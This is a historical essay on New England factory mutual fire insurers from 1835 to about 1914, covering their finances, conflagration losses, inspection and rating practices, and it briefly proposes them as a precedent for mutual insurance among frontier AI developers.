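# Factory mutual fire insurance as a precedent for self-regulation by AI developers

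## What the factory mutuals were and how they began

A factory mutual was a fire insurance company owned by the manufacturers it insured. The first one opened in Providence, Rhode Island, in 1835, when the mill owner Zachariah Allen and other manufacturers agreed to cover one another's fire losses. By 1900 about twenty such companies, nearly all in New England, insured roughly $1 billion of property. A mill owner who took out a policy became a member of the company, which expected members to build, equip and run their mills so that fires seldom started and did not spread. In *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900), Edward Atkinson wrote that he knew of no other undertaking that made prevention its main purpose and the payment of losses incidental. Atkinson gives the fullest account of the system's early history, but he was not a disinterested source, since he had been president of a Boston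 factory mutual since 1878.

### The mill as a fire hazard

*The Textile Factory in Pre-Civil War Rhode Island*, by the architectural historian Theodore Sande, describes the state's textile mills of the 1830s as narrow buildings of stone or wood, usually three or four storeys high, about 40 feet wide and 80 to 95 feet long. In its account, cotton or wool fibres hung thick in the air and stuck to the walls and ceilings, the floors were oily, and machines ran hot or threw sparks. Until gaslight arrived in about 1850, the only artificial light came from candles and oil lamps. Where a mill had a stair tower, its stairs were the only way in or out.

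The fire risk was worst in the picker room, where machines opened the raw cotton or wool before spinning and loose fibre lay everywhere. The mutuals at first declined to insure picker rooms. Atkinson found no sign that anyone else insured them separately, and supposed that the owners carried the risk themselves.

A mill's fire risk depended heavily on its floors. Builders traditionally laid thin boards over light joists, which burn through quickly. Slow-burning construction, as the trade called it, instead used a few very thick timbers, which char on the outside but keep carrying their load for some time. James Montgomery, a Scottish observer who saw such mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, in the late 1830s, described beams of about 14 by 12 inches, set five feet apart, under three inches of plank and another inch of board. British manufacturers had already built mills with iron beams and brick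 arches. New Englanders knew of this method, Sande writes, but generally thought it too expensive, and they had plenty of good timber.

Many mills were also well outside any town with fire engines, because owners built where falling water could drive the machinery. Atkinson held that the time to put out a fire is the first five minutes. His companies' figures from later decades showed that isolated mills lost more, in proportion to the sums insured, than mills in the large factory cities, where neighbours could turn their own hoses on a fire and the city's firemen were close by.

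### Insurance, and two things that go wrong with it

Fire insurance lets an owner swap a large uncertain loss for a small certain one. Each owner pays a premium, and because most buildings do not burn in any given year, the insurer can use the premiums to compensate the few owners whose buildings do. In January 1841, for example, an insurer in Worcester, Massachusetts, covered a cotton mill and its equipment for $11,000 at a premium of $151.25, just under 1.4 per cent of the sum insured (Conway Historical Society, *Insurance Policy for Leach & Wells Cotton Mill*). If the policy ran for a year, the premiums from 73 such mills would have just covered the total loss of one, with almost nothing left for salaries or a second fire.

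Investors own a stock insurer, put up its capital and take its profits and losses. A mutual has no outside investors, because its policyholders own it. Each member of a factory mutual paid a cash premium deposit at the start of the policy, and the company used these deposits to cover fire losses and expenses. It returned the unspent part to members as a dividend. If the deposits ran short, it could demand a further payment, called an assessment.

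Mutuals are older than stock companies in American fire insurance. The insurance historian Dalit Baranoff begins her account with a society that Charleston residents founded in 1735 and that a major fire put out of business in 1741. Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia Contributionship followed and was more successful. Stock companies became prominent after the War of Independence, in part because their capital let them cover larger amounts than mutuals could, and more than seventy had received charters by 1810. But their capital was still limited. In 1835, the year Allen founded his company, a fire destroyed New York's business district and bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 local fire insurers. A fire like this, which spreads across many separate properties and causes many claims at once, is called a conflagration.

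Even without a conflagration, an insurer of either type has two standing problems. The first is moral hazard, which means that people have less reason to take care once someone else bears the loss. A fully insured owner who buys a fire pump spends his own money, but much of the saving goes to his insurer. The second is adverse selection, which means that worse risks tend to buy insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from better ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the mills in a district have a 1 per cent chance of burning down each year and the other half a 3 per cent chance. An insurer who cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone about 2 per cent, plus costs. Owners of the safer mills then pay double what their risk justifies, and some of them give up their policies. The mills that remain insured are riskier on average, so the insurer has to raise the rate, and more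 owners of safer mills leave.

An insurer that inspects each mill and sets its premium according to the risk gives the owner a reason to buy a pump, and gives owners of safe mills a reason to stay insured.

### Allen's mill and the refused discount

Allen had trained as a lawyer before he went into manufacturing. In 1822 he built a woollen mill, later known as Allendale, on the Woonasquatucket River in North Providence. The biographical article *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)* lists his precautions against fire: a rotary fire pump, copper-riveted hose, central heating in place of stoves among the machines, heavy beams and planks, roof shingles set in mortar, and a fire wall to cut off the picker room.

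Later writers gave Allen some credit that has not held up. The National Park Service's *National Register of Historic Places Inventory*, in a nomination that Sande prepared in 1971, calls Allendale the earliest known example of slow-burning construction. But Sande's own article lists a Woonsocket mill of 1827 as the earliest he had found in Rhode Island, and cites an English mill of 1816 that seems to have used the same method. In SAH Archipedia's *Condominiums and Offices (Allendale Mill and Company Store)*, architectural historians now call Allen's building a pioneer example rather than the first.

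The claim that the mill had sprinklers is shakier. It appears in Small State Big History, a Rhode Island local-history site, and in Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, a library's note on an old insurance map. Neither describes the device. It cannot have been an automatic sprinkler, which opens by itself in the heat of a fire. FM's *Our history*, the account given by the company that descends from Allen's, dates the introduction of the fire sprinkler to 1874, and FM would have good reason to claim an earlier date for its founder if it could. A sprinkler in 1822 could only have been something like a line of perforated pipe that someone had to supply with water by opening a valve or starting the pump. Allen had a pump, so he could have fed such a pipe. But the biographical article lists his equipment item by item and mentions no sprinklers. The Park Service's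 nomination does not mention them either, though this is weaker evidence because it deals mainly with the building itself. Either Allen had hand-operated pipes, or later writers applied a modern word to his pump and hoses. The evidence does not settle which, but either way his equipment was not an early version of the automatic sprinklers that the mutuals began to require half a century later.

Allen asked his insurer to lower his premium, and the insurer refused. According to Small State Big History, insurers of the time relied on the premiums of good risks to subsidize poor ones and ignored an owner's past losses and likely future ones. Hagley adds that rates were rising for all mill owners in 1835, whatever their record. Both accounts are brief modern retellings, but Baranoff's description of the wider trade makes them believable. Baranoff reports that agents long set rates from personal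 knowledge of local conditions, and that insurers did not share detailed charts until the local rating boards of the 1880s. Some boards then began to penalize defects such as missing fire doors and to reward improvements.

Insurers that charged "one rate for the whole class" still charged different rates for different kinds of property, such as storehouses and mills. In 1850 the mutuals charged from 40 cents per $100 on some storehouses to $1.50 on certain mills, and Atkinson understood that they had based these rates on the schedules of older stock companies. Allen complained that he got nothing for having made his mill safer than other mills.

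Some insurers did not want to insure mills at all. Atkinson recalled asking the president of one of Boston's most prosperous fire insurance companies, in about 1850, whether it would insure cotton mills. The president said yes, "we will insure them to burn up at a very low rate", but he would not insure them against fire at any rate. He thought a cotton mill so certain to burn that he would gladly have bet on it. Atkinson adds that the great Boston fire wrecked that company. He told the story decades afterwards as the head of a competitor, and it does not describe every stock insurer. Allen had been able to buy cover before 1835, even if he disliked the price, and for many years stock companies provided the insurance on the largest mills that was beyond what the mutuals could carry.

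Allen responded by finding other Rhode Island mill owners who shared his views on fire, and in 1835 they set up the Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company. It accepted only factories it judged to be good risks, and it returned whatever premium remained at the end of the term. Atkinson was told that the early mutuals charged three-quarters of what stock companies did for the same property, so a member paid less at the outset and might also get some of that back.

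The arrangement addressed both of the insurer's problems. Adverse selection was less of a threat while the company was small because, according to Hagley's note, Allen and his associates would have known the other policyholders and which of them shared their views on risk. As for moral hazard, a careless member now drew on a fund that he owned jointly with men he did business among. Atkinson believed the system worked because of this shared interest. He argued that only owners and occupants can prevent fires, and that men who insure each other soon learn this. But he acknowledged that the companies had operated loosely in their first four decades. Until he began reorganizing the system in 1878, their officers inspected mills about once a year in what he called a "desultory manner", and kept no tables of losses by type of mill.

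### From one company to FM

The first company was too small to insure a large mill by itself. Its maximum line, the most it would risk on property exposed to one fire, was $15,000. To give members more cover, Allen founded a second company, the Rhode Island Mutual, in 1848, with the same limit. The Boston Manufacturers Mutual followed in 1850 with a limit of $30,000, so an owner who belonged to all three could insure one mill for $60,000. By the end of 1851, the Boston company had issued 180 policies to 110 members. The policies provided $3.3 million of insurance, but the company held only about $33,000 in premium deposits. Atkinson writes that in those years members and directors plainly relied more on the power to assess members than on cash in hand.

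More companies followed in waves. The table shows the eighteen New England companies that Atkinson lists. By 1900, two more in Philadelphia had joined them for inspection and similar work.

| Period | Companies founded |
|---|---|
| 1835–1850 | Manufacturers (1835), Rhode Island (1848), Boston Manufacturers (1850) |
| 1854–1860 | Firemen's (1854), Worcester Manufacturers (1855), State (1858), Arkwright (1860) |
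| 1868–1877 | Blackstone (1868), Fall River Manufacturers (1870), Mechanics (1871), What Cheer (1873), Enterprise and Merchants (1874), Hope and Cotton and Woolen Manufacturers (1875), American (1877) |
| 1886–1887 | Rubber Manufacturers (1886), Paper Mill (1887) |

Six of these companies date from the five years after the great fires of Chicago in 1871 and Boston in 1872. According to Baranoff, the two fires bankrupted 100 insurers, and Chicago policyholders recovered only about 40 percent of what their insurers owed them. Atkinson's explanation for the newer mutuals is that the older ones had already taken most of the established mills, while the newcomers covered concerns too large for the older companies to insure in full, along with other kinds of factory over a wider area. The fires may also have driven manufacturers away from the stock companies. The mutuals came through the fires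 in better shape than the stock companies, and Atkinson reports that none of them had to make an assessment between 1850 and 1900. They had also stayed out of crowded city districts, where an owner cannot control the fire risk in neighbouring buildings.

All the companies together had less than $200 million at risk in 1878 and about $1 billion by 1900. The number of companies kept rising to a peak of 42, then mergers reduced it to three by 1987. In 1999 these three, Allendale, Arkwright and Protection Mutual, combined with their affiliate Factory Mutual, as a public relations consultant for the new company announced in the trade press (Zenofsky, 1999). That company is today's FM, which says it insures one in three of the Fortune 1000.

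Some authors propose that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, insure one another as the mill owners did. These developers may cause losses that ordinary insurers will not cover, because the losses could be very large and insurers have little past experience to use in pricing them.

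## How members shared losses and what they paid

The premium deposit on the Boston Manufacturers Mutual's first policies averaged about 1 per cent of the sum insured. Members could owe much more in an assessment. Atkinson records that they signed notes for five times the cash premium, which the company could call on in an emergency.

### Deposits, dividends and assessments

Suppose an owner insures his mill for $100,000 at a rate of 1 per cent, so that he deposits $1,000. If fire losses and expenses use up 40 per cent of all the members' deposits, he gets a dividend of $600, and his insurance has cost him $400. If losses and expenses come to 250 per cent of deposits, he loses his $1,000 and owes an assessment of $1,500. The note limits his assessments to $5,000, which he would reach if losses and expenses came to six times the deposits. Past that point the company can't raise any more money,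 and members with burned mills have to accept less than their policies promised.

Requiring a deposit and further contributions towards losses was an old idea. Zartman (1909), in *Yale Readings in Insurance*, reprints a history of insurance by Richard Bissell, an officer of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company. Bissell describes London's Friendly Society of 1683, whose policyholders left a deposit worth five annual payments and agreed to contribute up to 30 shillings per £100 of cover, or 1.5 per cent of the sum insured, towards one another's losses. A factory mutual member who paid a 1 per cent premium was liable for another 5 per cent. Bissell, whose company was a stock insurer, thought that commercial customers had come to favour stock insurers largely because they owed them nothing beyond a fixed premium.

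The Boston company's members were still signing notes in 1878, though many objected to them and Atkinson considered them unnecessary. The mutuals soon sought a change in the law so that accepting a policy would create the same liability as signing a note. The policy then replaced the note, but Atkinson does not give the year.

Members also had an interest in how the company settled claims, because every dollar it paid to one member came from the others. By 1900, representatives of the owner and of the insurers worked out the loss together. Atkinson reports that Park Brothers of Pittsburgh, while clearing up after a fire, found machinery they had claimed as a total loss in fair condition and returned nearly $10,000. He also describes four cases in which owners had left items out of their claims and the companies later paid the difference. Atkinson introduced policies that insured a mill and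 its contents for a single sum. Older policies had set separate amounts for buildings, machinery and stock, so an owner who divided his cover badly could pay for full insurance and still bear much of a loss himself.

### The maximum line

The early companies were small compared with the mills they insured. At the end of 1851, the total loss of one mill insured at the Boston company's $30,000 limit would have used up nine-tenths of the company's deposits, and two such losses would have forced it to assess its members.

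Atkinson's rule was that yearly premium income should be three to four times the maximum line, the most the company would insure on a single risk, so that assessments on members would be very unlikely. At that level, the worst single fire would take between a quarter and a third of the year's premiums, and members would receive a smaller dividend instead of a bill.

| Year | Premium income | Maximum line | Income as a multiple of the line |
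|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–51 (about 16 months) | $33,320 | $30,000 | 1.1 |
| 1865 | $114,537 | $50,000 | 2.3 |
| 1878 | $366,000 | $80,000 | 4.6 |

By these figures the company already met the rule in 1878.

Atkinson thought many members misjudged how safe a policy was. They did not want "too many eggs in one basket", so they looked at the size of the policy and ignored the size of the company behind it. He argued that a $200,000 policy from a company with $900,000 of yearly income was as safe as a $20,000 policy from one with $90,000. This is right if the larger company insures as many mills as the smaller one and its mills are no more likely to burn together. Using fewer, larger companies also saved on running costs.

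Owners of large mills divided their insurance among the companies. In the 1860s most of them let Edward Manton, who ran both the Boston company and the Rhode Island Mutual, decide the split. He usually gave the Boston company two parts of the insurance on each mill and the other companies one part each. There were seven companies in 1865, so the Boston company's usual share was a quarter. If its $50,000 limit was a quarter of what all seven could cover, the group could insure a mill for about $200,000.

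The stock insurers that took the excess charged the same rate as the mutuals but returned no dividend, so this part of the cover was much more expensive. For example, an owner in 1865 might need $300,000 of insurance at 1 per cent, with the mutuals covering $200,000. If the mutuals used 40 per cent of their deposits that year, he would pay them $2,000 and get $1,200 back. He would pay a stock insurer $1,000 for the remaining $100,000 and get nothing back. In 1878, Atkinson found that the mutuals still could not safely carry the whole insurance of several of the largest mills.

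### Why the fires had to be independent

The maximum line limits what a company can lose on one property, but not how many properties burn at once. To keep that number low, the mutuals depended on fires being independent, meaning that a fire at one member's mill did not make a fire at another's more likely.

In an invented example, a company has 400 members, and each pays a 1 per cent deposit on $100,000 of cover. The company collects $400,000 a year, four times the most it insures on any one mill, as Atkinson's rule requires. Each mill has a 1-in-250 chance of burning down in any year. Leaving aside expenses and smaller fires, the company loses an average of 1.6 mills a year, or $160,000, which is 40 per cent of its deposits. If the fires are independent, five or more mills burn down in about one year in 43, and in a year with exactly five, each member owes an assessment of $250. Ten or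 more burn down in about one year in 150,000, and each member then owes at least $1,500.

Now suppose that the same 400 mills stand so close together that any serious fire destroys them all, and that the chance of such a fire is 1 in 250 each year. The average loss is still $160,000 a year. In most years members get their whole deposit back. But when the fire comes, the company owes $40 million and can raise at most $2.4 million from deposits and notes, or six cents for each dollar of claims. It also has to collect the assessment from members whose mills have just burned down.

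Real mills fell between these extremes, much closer to the first. Atkinson lists 1,927 fires that cost the Boston company a total of about $4.02 million in its first fifty years. He counts only five that did considerable damage to a second property or section.

| How the fire spread | Boston company's loss |
|---|---|
| An explosion threw down two walls between the halves of a weaving building | $225,000 |
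| Untrained men disabled the fire apparatus, and the fire reached a storehouse 120 feet away | $122,914 |
| A fire began at an engine while the sprinklers were incomplete and work on the pumps had put the steam pump out of use | $120,000 |
| A gas explosion blew down the wall between two sections, although the fire doors were closed | $100,011 |
| Two mills 60 feet apart burned after the city fire department drew off the water to protect other property | $59,137 |

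These five fires were about a quarter of one per cent of all fires but caused more than 15 per cent of the losses. They also show that a maximum line limited losses only if the underwriters judged correctly what counted as one property. In the costliest case, they had treated the two halves of a building as separate risks because an engine room and two walls stood between them. The company had therefore insured both halves when the explosion destroyed the whole building in about twenty minutes.

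Atkinson was sure that automatic sprinklers where the fires began would have prevented the four largest losses, though he was judging with hindsight and had spent two decades promoting sprinklers. But the companies learned from such cases. Before the engine fire, the Boston company had already reduced its usual share of the mill's insurance until the owners finished the sprinklers and installed another pump. The fire came six weeks too early for these improvements to help, and it caused the mutuals' largest combined loss from a single fire up to 1900.

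Some directors worried more about the big factory cities, where many mills stood along the same canals. Atkinson replied that in fifty years no fire there had spread destructively from one separately insured mill to another, even in high winds, because neighbouring mills helped put fires out.

Even a careful owner in a crowded commercial district could not expect his insurance to become as cheap as a mill owner's, because he had no control over his neighbours. The mutuals therefore refused to insure goods that members stored in city warehouses, though members often asked them to. In 1883 Atkinson proposed a stock company for these districts. It was to have $1 million of capital in Boston and spend $300,000 of it on pumps, pipes and hydrants. Investors' capital would back the policies, so the owners would face no assessments. He thought the equipment would make a great conflagration almost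 impossible, but he admitted this was a theory.

### Chicago and Boston

The Chicago fire of October 1871 burned more than 2,000 acres and close to 18,000 buildings. Baranoff puts the insured losses at $90 million to $100 million and reports that 68 of the roughly 200 insurers doing business in the city went bankrupt. Competition had pushed insurers to base premiums on their costs in ordinary years, which left them too little to cover a fire that a city might suffer once or twice in a generation.

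The Boston fire of November 1872 was smaller but struck a district full of insured commercial property. *The Great Boston Fire* (DeCrow, 1922) puts the damage at about 65 acres, more than 750 buildings and some $75 million, though the area is uncertain because Baranoff gives 40 acres and Atkinson 50. Insured losses exceeded $50 million and bankrupted another 32 companies, and policyholders recovered about 70 per cent of what they were owed. In 1873, the Massachusetts House of Representatives recorded that one New York insurer had withdrawn from the state two days after the fire, and that 28 companies had since been admitted to do business there.

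The factory mutuals got through the Chicago fire of 1871 and the Boston fire of 1872 without an assessment on their members. Atkinson argues that if the mills had been insured in any other way, much of their cover would have become worthless twice. His general point agrees with Baranoff's figures for the wider trade, but he doesn't mention that owners of the largest mills still relied on stock insurers for part of their cover. Any of those insurers that also had policies in Chicago or Boston could fail because of a fire outside the mill, sometimes hundreds of miles away.

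A mutual insurer could still fail. Two other Massachusetts mutuals, the Massachusetts and the Union, neither of them a factory mutual, were in receivership by March 1873, when the state's highest court ruled on their assessments. Justice Wells explained in *Commonwealth v. Massachusetts Mutual Fire Insurance* (1873) that the Massachusetts company could assess a member up to twice the member's premium and deposit, and the Union company up to an amount equal to the premium and deposit. The Union's claims exceeded its assets and its maximum assessment combined. The Massachusetts company's claims were likely to absorb its whole assessment.

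The ruling also shows what members of a failed mutual had agreed to. Policyholders argued that they should owe less if their policies had not run their full term, or that the company should compensate them for their lost insurance. Wells rejected both arguments. Each member was "at the same time, insurer and insured", and as an insurer he was liable for all losses during his membership, up to his limit. The company could cancel his policy and still assess him. Until his policy ended, the profits it credited to him each month could also be used to pay other people's losses. Another mutual, the Dorchester, was before the court on the same day. Wells records in *Commonwealth v. Dorchester Mutual Fire Insurance* that its directors had voted to collect money from policyholders because heavy losses had exhausted its cash.

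A factory mutual's note for five times the premium was a larger reserve than either failed company had. These fires never tested it, because the factory mutuals had avoided the districts that burned. Stock insurers limited the same danger by insuring only a very small share of each property. Baranoff reports that after the 1870s they rarely covered more than $10,000 on one property, or even within one city block, and that twenty or more firms might share a single commercial building. The Boston Manufacturers Mutual could risk $80,000 on one mill in 1878 because it expected any fire there to be confined to that mill.

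### Salem

This expectation failed on 25 June 1914 in Salem, Massachusetts. The Naumkeag Steam Cotton Company's mills stood on a point of land with the harbour on three sides. The fourth side was vacant or thinly settled when the company began to build, but closely packed wooden tenements had gradually covered it. The mutuals knew this but had believed that the company's own equipment could protect the mills, according to *Salem Conflagration and Destruction of the Mills of Naumkeag Steam Cotton Co* (Smith, 1914), a report that their inspection department prepared and sent to members.

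The mill was well protected against fire, with sprinklers throughout, brick walls, heavy timber floors, a modern system of yard pipes and two pumps that could each deliver 1,000 gallons a minute. The fire began early in the afternoon among leather and shoe workshops more than a mile away. At about six o'clock the wind shifted and drove the fire through the tenements towards the mill. It reached the cotton storehouses shortly before seven.

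The defences then failed one after another. City water pressure fell below ten pounds, from the normal fifty. No public fire engine came to the mill. Some of the mill's firemen had watched their own homes burn and did not know whether their families were safe. There were too few men to cover 1,500 feet of frontage. The pumps kept up good pressure until about nine o'clock, when one broke down. Mechanics repaired it in about fifteen minutes, but by then so many sprinklers had opened that the pumps could not restore the pressure. The last men left soon after ten with the pumps still running. Only two storehouses survived. One of them, a concrete building with automatic fire shutters, was exposed to the full heat of the fire, but none of the sprinklers inside opened.

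Smith concluded that ordinary protection could not save a property from a conflagration, and that its walls, window frames and cornices had to resist fire on their own. This changes what an inspector has to look for, because a mill could meet every requirement on its own site and still face more danger each year as other people built around it. The owner had no more control over nearby tenements than a Boston merchant had over the shop next door. Atkinson's fifty years without a conflagration loss was too short a period to rule one out.

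The fire burned for about thirteen hours and left 20,000 people homeless, according to the Massachusetts Archives. Smith puts the total damage at $14 million to $16 million and the mutuals' share at about $3 million, nearly all of it at Naumkeag. By comparison, the Boston company had paid about $4 million for all its fires between 1850 and 1900.

Smith does not explain how the companies met the claim, but a rough estimate suggests they could have met it without an assessment. In 1878 the mutuals together collected about 0.9 per cent of the sums they insured. At that rate, they would have collected about $9 million a year on the $1 billion they insured in 1900, three times the Salem loss. Even at half the rate, a year's deposits would have covered the loss if other losses and expenses were moderate. Members would then have paid for Salem through smaller dividends. The companies printed the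 second edition of Smith's report in August 1914 and still advertised on its last page that they returned a large proportion of premiums to policyholders.

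## How mills were admitted, inspected, priced and expelled

A factory mutual had to know which mills were likely to burn. Until 1878, Edward Manton, who ran the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, and William Whiting, its secretary, held most of that knowledge. Atkinson writes that everything depended on their personal knowledge and extraordinary memories. The directors held no regular meetings. The officers usually made their yearly visit to a mill a few weeks before its policy expired, so an owner could guess when to tidy up.

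This had worked while the companies were small, but by 1878 they had grown and the mills were changing. The new dangers Atkinson lists included larger floors, more storeys, faster machines, new dyes and mineral oil. Electricity would soon follow. Even someone who remembered every fire since 1850 would have known little about some of these dangers.

### The reforms of 1878

Atkinson replaced Manton as president of the Boston company in February 1878 and began by cancelling insurance on mills that the company could not bring up to standard. It cancelled a large amount that year and the next, but new business more than made up for this. The company wrote $43 million of insurance in 1878 and $44.5 million in 1879. Atkinson does not say how many owners lost their cover.

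He also replaced the yearly visits with quarterly inspections under Whiting. At first the Boston company kept the accounts and charged the older mutuals and some of the newer ones according to their use of the service. Later all the companies formed and jointly paid for an association that inspected mills, and their executive officers met every month.

A large mill might have policies from seven or more companies, and before joint inspection, each company's officers visited separately. With joint inspection, one inspector could report to all of them, which also made it harder for an owner to hide from one company a fault that another had found. The companies still made their own decisions, and their boards disagreed about, for instance, how serious the risk of conflagration was and about some kinds of lighting.

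### Application and survey

An owner who wanted insurance in the 1890s had to approach the companies himself. The older mutuals signed every contract in Boston or Providence, even for mills in other states. They employed no agents or brokers and paid no commissions, so no salesman could earn money by getting a doubtful mill accepted.

Applications could be detailed. *Insurance Mapping and Industrial Archeology*, by Wright, cites an 1844 application in which the Blackinton Woolen Mill listed its machines and stated whether their frames were iron or wood. By 1900 applicants could also get the mutuals' circulars free, including plans for several types of mill and storehouse, specifications for pumps and hose, and lists of approved makers. An owner who used them could correct many faults before an inspector arrived.

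The company also had to decide whether it trusted a mill's managers, and Atkinson concluded that a mutual needed to be as sure of them as of the mill. The Boston company's second-largest loss had become so large because untrained men disabled the fire apparatus, a failing that no drawing of the building would have shown.

A surveyor then recorded the property. John Freeman, an engineer the mutuals had hired in 1886, published rules for this work in 1893, which Wright quotes. An inspector was to learn as much as he could about the machinery and processes "without making himself offensive", and to name each room so that someone who had never seen the mill would understand what went on there. The workers' own names could mislead. In an "opening room", men might only open bales of cotton, or they might run picker machines, which were much more dangerous. In a paper mill, an "engine" could be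 a steam engine or a machine that beat rags into pulp.

The finished plans had three kinds of drawing, according to The Henry Ford's *Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company Records*: a layout of the buildings, a cross-section showing the work on each floor, and a bird's-eye view. Colours showed the building materials, for example red for brick and yellow for wooden frames. The plans also gave the type of machinery and the number of workers in each area.

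The mutuals surveyed mills more than once. The Osher Map Library exhibits two plans of the Peace Dale woollen mill in Rhode Island, one from the Boston company's survey in July 1884 and one from the associated companies' survey in October 1892. The 1884 plan includes a site plan, a perspective drawing and 17 cross-sections. Hagley dates the start of the companies' joint inspections and plans to the late 1870s, while Wright dates their plan department to the late 1880s. The 1884 plan carries only the Boston company's name, so the companies may have inspected mills jointly for some years before they drew plans jointly.

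A later sheet, the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies' *Davis Mills (Cotton Mill), Fall River, Mass* (1920), shows what a surveyor checked. E. B. Tolman visited the mill on 22 July 1920. The sheet gives the buildings' dimensions and the use of each floor and room, describes the power, fuel, stock and finished product, and covers the water supplies and fire equipment at length.

Underwriters used these plans to judge mills they had not visited. Wright notes that the mutuals' early plans had less text than those of commercial map-makers because a fuller written inspection report went with them. Atkinson did much of his supervision from his office by reading the inspectors' reports. Ordinary members also saw some of the department's work, at least after an instructive fire. For example, they received Smith's report on Salem.

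An incomplete record could cost the owner money. Sometimes a fire damaged an outlying building that the owner had assumed his policy covered but the underwriters did not know about. Atkinson says the companies reluctantly refused to pay in such cases.

### How good were the inspectors' judgements?

After some years of quarterly inspections, Atkinson and Whiting each rated every insured mill from one to five for its merits and safeguards. They differed by one point on fewer than ten mills and by two points on only one, where Whiting knew of dangers that Atkinson had missed. They agreed on all the rest.

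Atkinson took this as a very satisfactory test of both men's judgement and of the inspections. It is good evidence that the company applied its standards consistently, which mattered for fairness to members, but weaker evidence that the standards were right. The two men had worked together for years and relied on the same inspection system, so they probably shared many of the same mistakes. A better test would have compared the marks with the fires that followed, but Atkinson does not report one.

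### The ten classes

In 1879 the Boston company began to check its rates against its own losses. It divided the mills and other properties it insured into ten classes and, for each class, compared the losses since the company's founding with the sums insured and the premiums received. Losses had used up more than 60 per cent of the premiums in one class and only 10 per cent in another.

Differences like these meant that some members of a mutual were paying for others. Suppose two owners, one in each of these classes, each deposit $1,000, and the company returns 60 per cent of every deposit. Each owner pays $400 for the year. But over time, fires cost more than $600 for every $1,000 deposited in the first owner's class, and only $100 in the second's. The second owner is subsidizing the first, much as Allen had complained of doing at his stock insurer.

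The company raised rates in the classes with heavy losses and had members in those classes install more complete protection. In the other classes it cut rates slightly and waited. Atkinson thought only three of the ten classes had enough properties to establish a rule, and in the others one large fire could distort the average for years.

A hypothetical class of ten mills shows how serious this problem was. Each mill is insured for $50,000 at 1 per cent, so the class pays $140,000 in premiums over 28 years. As in the earlier example, each mill has a 1-in-250 chance of burning down in any year. Ignoring smaller fires, about a third of such classes would lose no mill over the 28 years. A little over a third would lose one, which would use up 36 per cent of the premiums, and the rest would lose two or more, which would use up at least 71 per cent. All these classes are equally dangerous, yet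 their records differ by more than those of the best and worst of the Boston company's ten classes. If the company had set rates directly from its table, it would have charged some members more for bad luck and others less for good luck.

Atkinson still thought the figures were necessary, but he warned that an underwriter who relied on them alone would either fail or treat members very unfairly. This applied especially to the president of a mutual, who had to keep a fair balance between members as well as collect enough money. The company went on adjusting rates, adding mills and dropping poor ones. By 1900, Atkinson believed that the ratio of losses to premiums was about as even across classes as it was ever likely to be.

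### Dangerous rooms, mills and materials

The mutuals sometimes required extra protection against an unusual danger instead of refusing to insure it or only charging more. They at first declined to insure picker rooms, but then had mills protect them far more heavily than the rest of the mill. Atkinson later calculated that picker buildings had lost less, in proportion to their value, than the main mills, though he does not give the figures behind this result.

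The companies could charge a higher rate as a temporary measure, as they did with paper mills. Losses on these mills were far above average. One of their worst features was the long hollow roof that owners commonly built over the paper-making machines because they thought they needed it to prevent condensation. The companies had to persuade the owners to rebuild or else drop them, and they chose persuasion, charging more in the meantime.

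They also founded the Paper Mill Mutual in 1887, so that paper manufacturers could serve as directors and learn how to build and protect their mills. According to Atkinson, the layout of paper mills then changed completely, and the new designs also made it easier to handle the stock. In the ten years before 1900, the Boston company had no paper mill loss of more than $5,000. Ten good years could be partly luck, given Atkinson's warning about small classes, but luck is less likely to explain all of the improvement because the buildings had changed first.

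Piles of soft coal in mill yards sometimes caught fire by themselves, and the mutuals found only one variety that never had. Requiring members to buy it would have given its owners a monopoly, and Atkinson thought the higher price would have cost members much more than the fires did. With the agreement of everyone concerned, the companies stopped insuring coal against spontaneous combustion but still covered the mill if burning coal set it alight. A member who stored coal badly now paid for the coal he lost, usually a small sum, while the other members still shared the cost of a mill fire that could ruin him.

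Atkinson refused to insure any mill that used gasoline or naphtha vapour for lighting. The vapour could separate from the air in the pipes, sink to the lowest point and flow towards a flame or a furnace. Some other mutuals did not adopt this rule. Members could use naphtha for other purposes, such as cleaning wool, if they followed safety rules and the company attached its written permission to the policy.

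The companies acted against acetylene, then a new gas for lighting, before they had suffered any losses from acetylene fires. Atkinson cites a chemistry book that gives its ignition temperature as about 900°F, compared with 1,198°F for coal gas, and its explosive range as 3 to 82 per cent in air, compared with 7 to 29 per cent for coal gas. When members asked about particular acetylene lamps and generators, the companies replied that the gas itself was the problem, however safe the apparatus looked, and that they would probably not insure mills that used it.

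### Renewal and expulsion

The company inspected a mill for as long as it insured it, and could ask for changes when each policy ended. It could renew the policy on condition that the owner installed new equipment by an agreed date, and it could insure a smaller share of the mill until he did. The Boston company was doing both at the mill where the engine fire broke out.

Some faults were part of the building. Several older mills were eight or nine storeys high, with a steep roof that could contain two storeys. One owner agreed to replace such a roof with a flat one of thick timber at a lower level and move the upper machinery to the ground, and he found that the mill also ran more cheaply. Atkinson says the companies dropped another large property of this kind "as soon as circumstances would permit", and its worst building burned soon afterwards. He does not explain what had held them back,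 but the remark suggests that dropping a large member could be awkward even when the officers were sure of the danger.

The companies also expelled members for dishonesty. Atkinson could remember only two or three who had tried to claim more than they had lost. The companies paid what they found to be the true loss, waited for the policies to expire, and then told the owners they could not remain members. An expelled owner presumably had to go back to a stock insurer.

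Fraud seems to have been rare. In the Boston company's first fifty years, Atkinson knew of no fire that an owner or occupant had set for the insurance money. He had suspected one, but years later an arsonist with no interest in the property confessed to it. Undetected fraud would not appear in this record, but the record is consistent with how the companies chose members. They looked for prosperous firms with competent managers, which usually had more to gain from a working mill than from a burned one.

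The company's rules applied even to Atkinson, its president, who insured his own library with the company because the president had to be a member. By his account, a barrel of packing material with a greasy ham bag at the bottom caught fire one night in his shed, next to a tank of kerosene. He had to include the fire in the company's monthly report. He added that, as president, he had warned himself that his policy would be cancelled if he kept combustible material in wooden barrels again.

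### Passing an inspection without being safe

An owner who saw the inspector as an opponent could try to satisfy him as cheaply as possible. Atkinson found that makers of poor fire hose encouraged this by advising owners to hang up cheap hose "in order to satisfy the insurance inspectors", and much of it proved worthless. An inspector who only checked that the hose was there would have passed it, because hose on a wall looks the same whether or not it will hold water under pressure.

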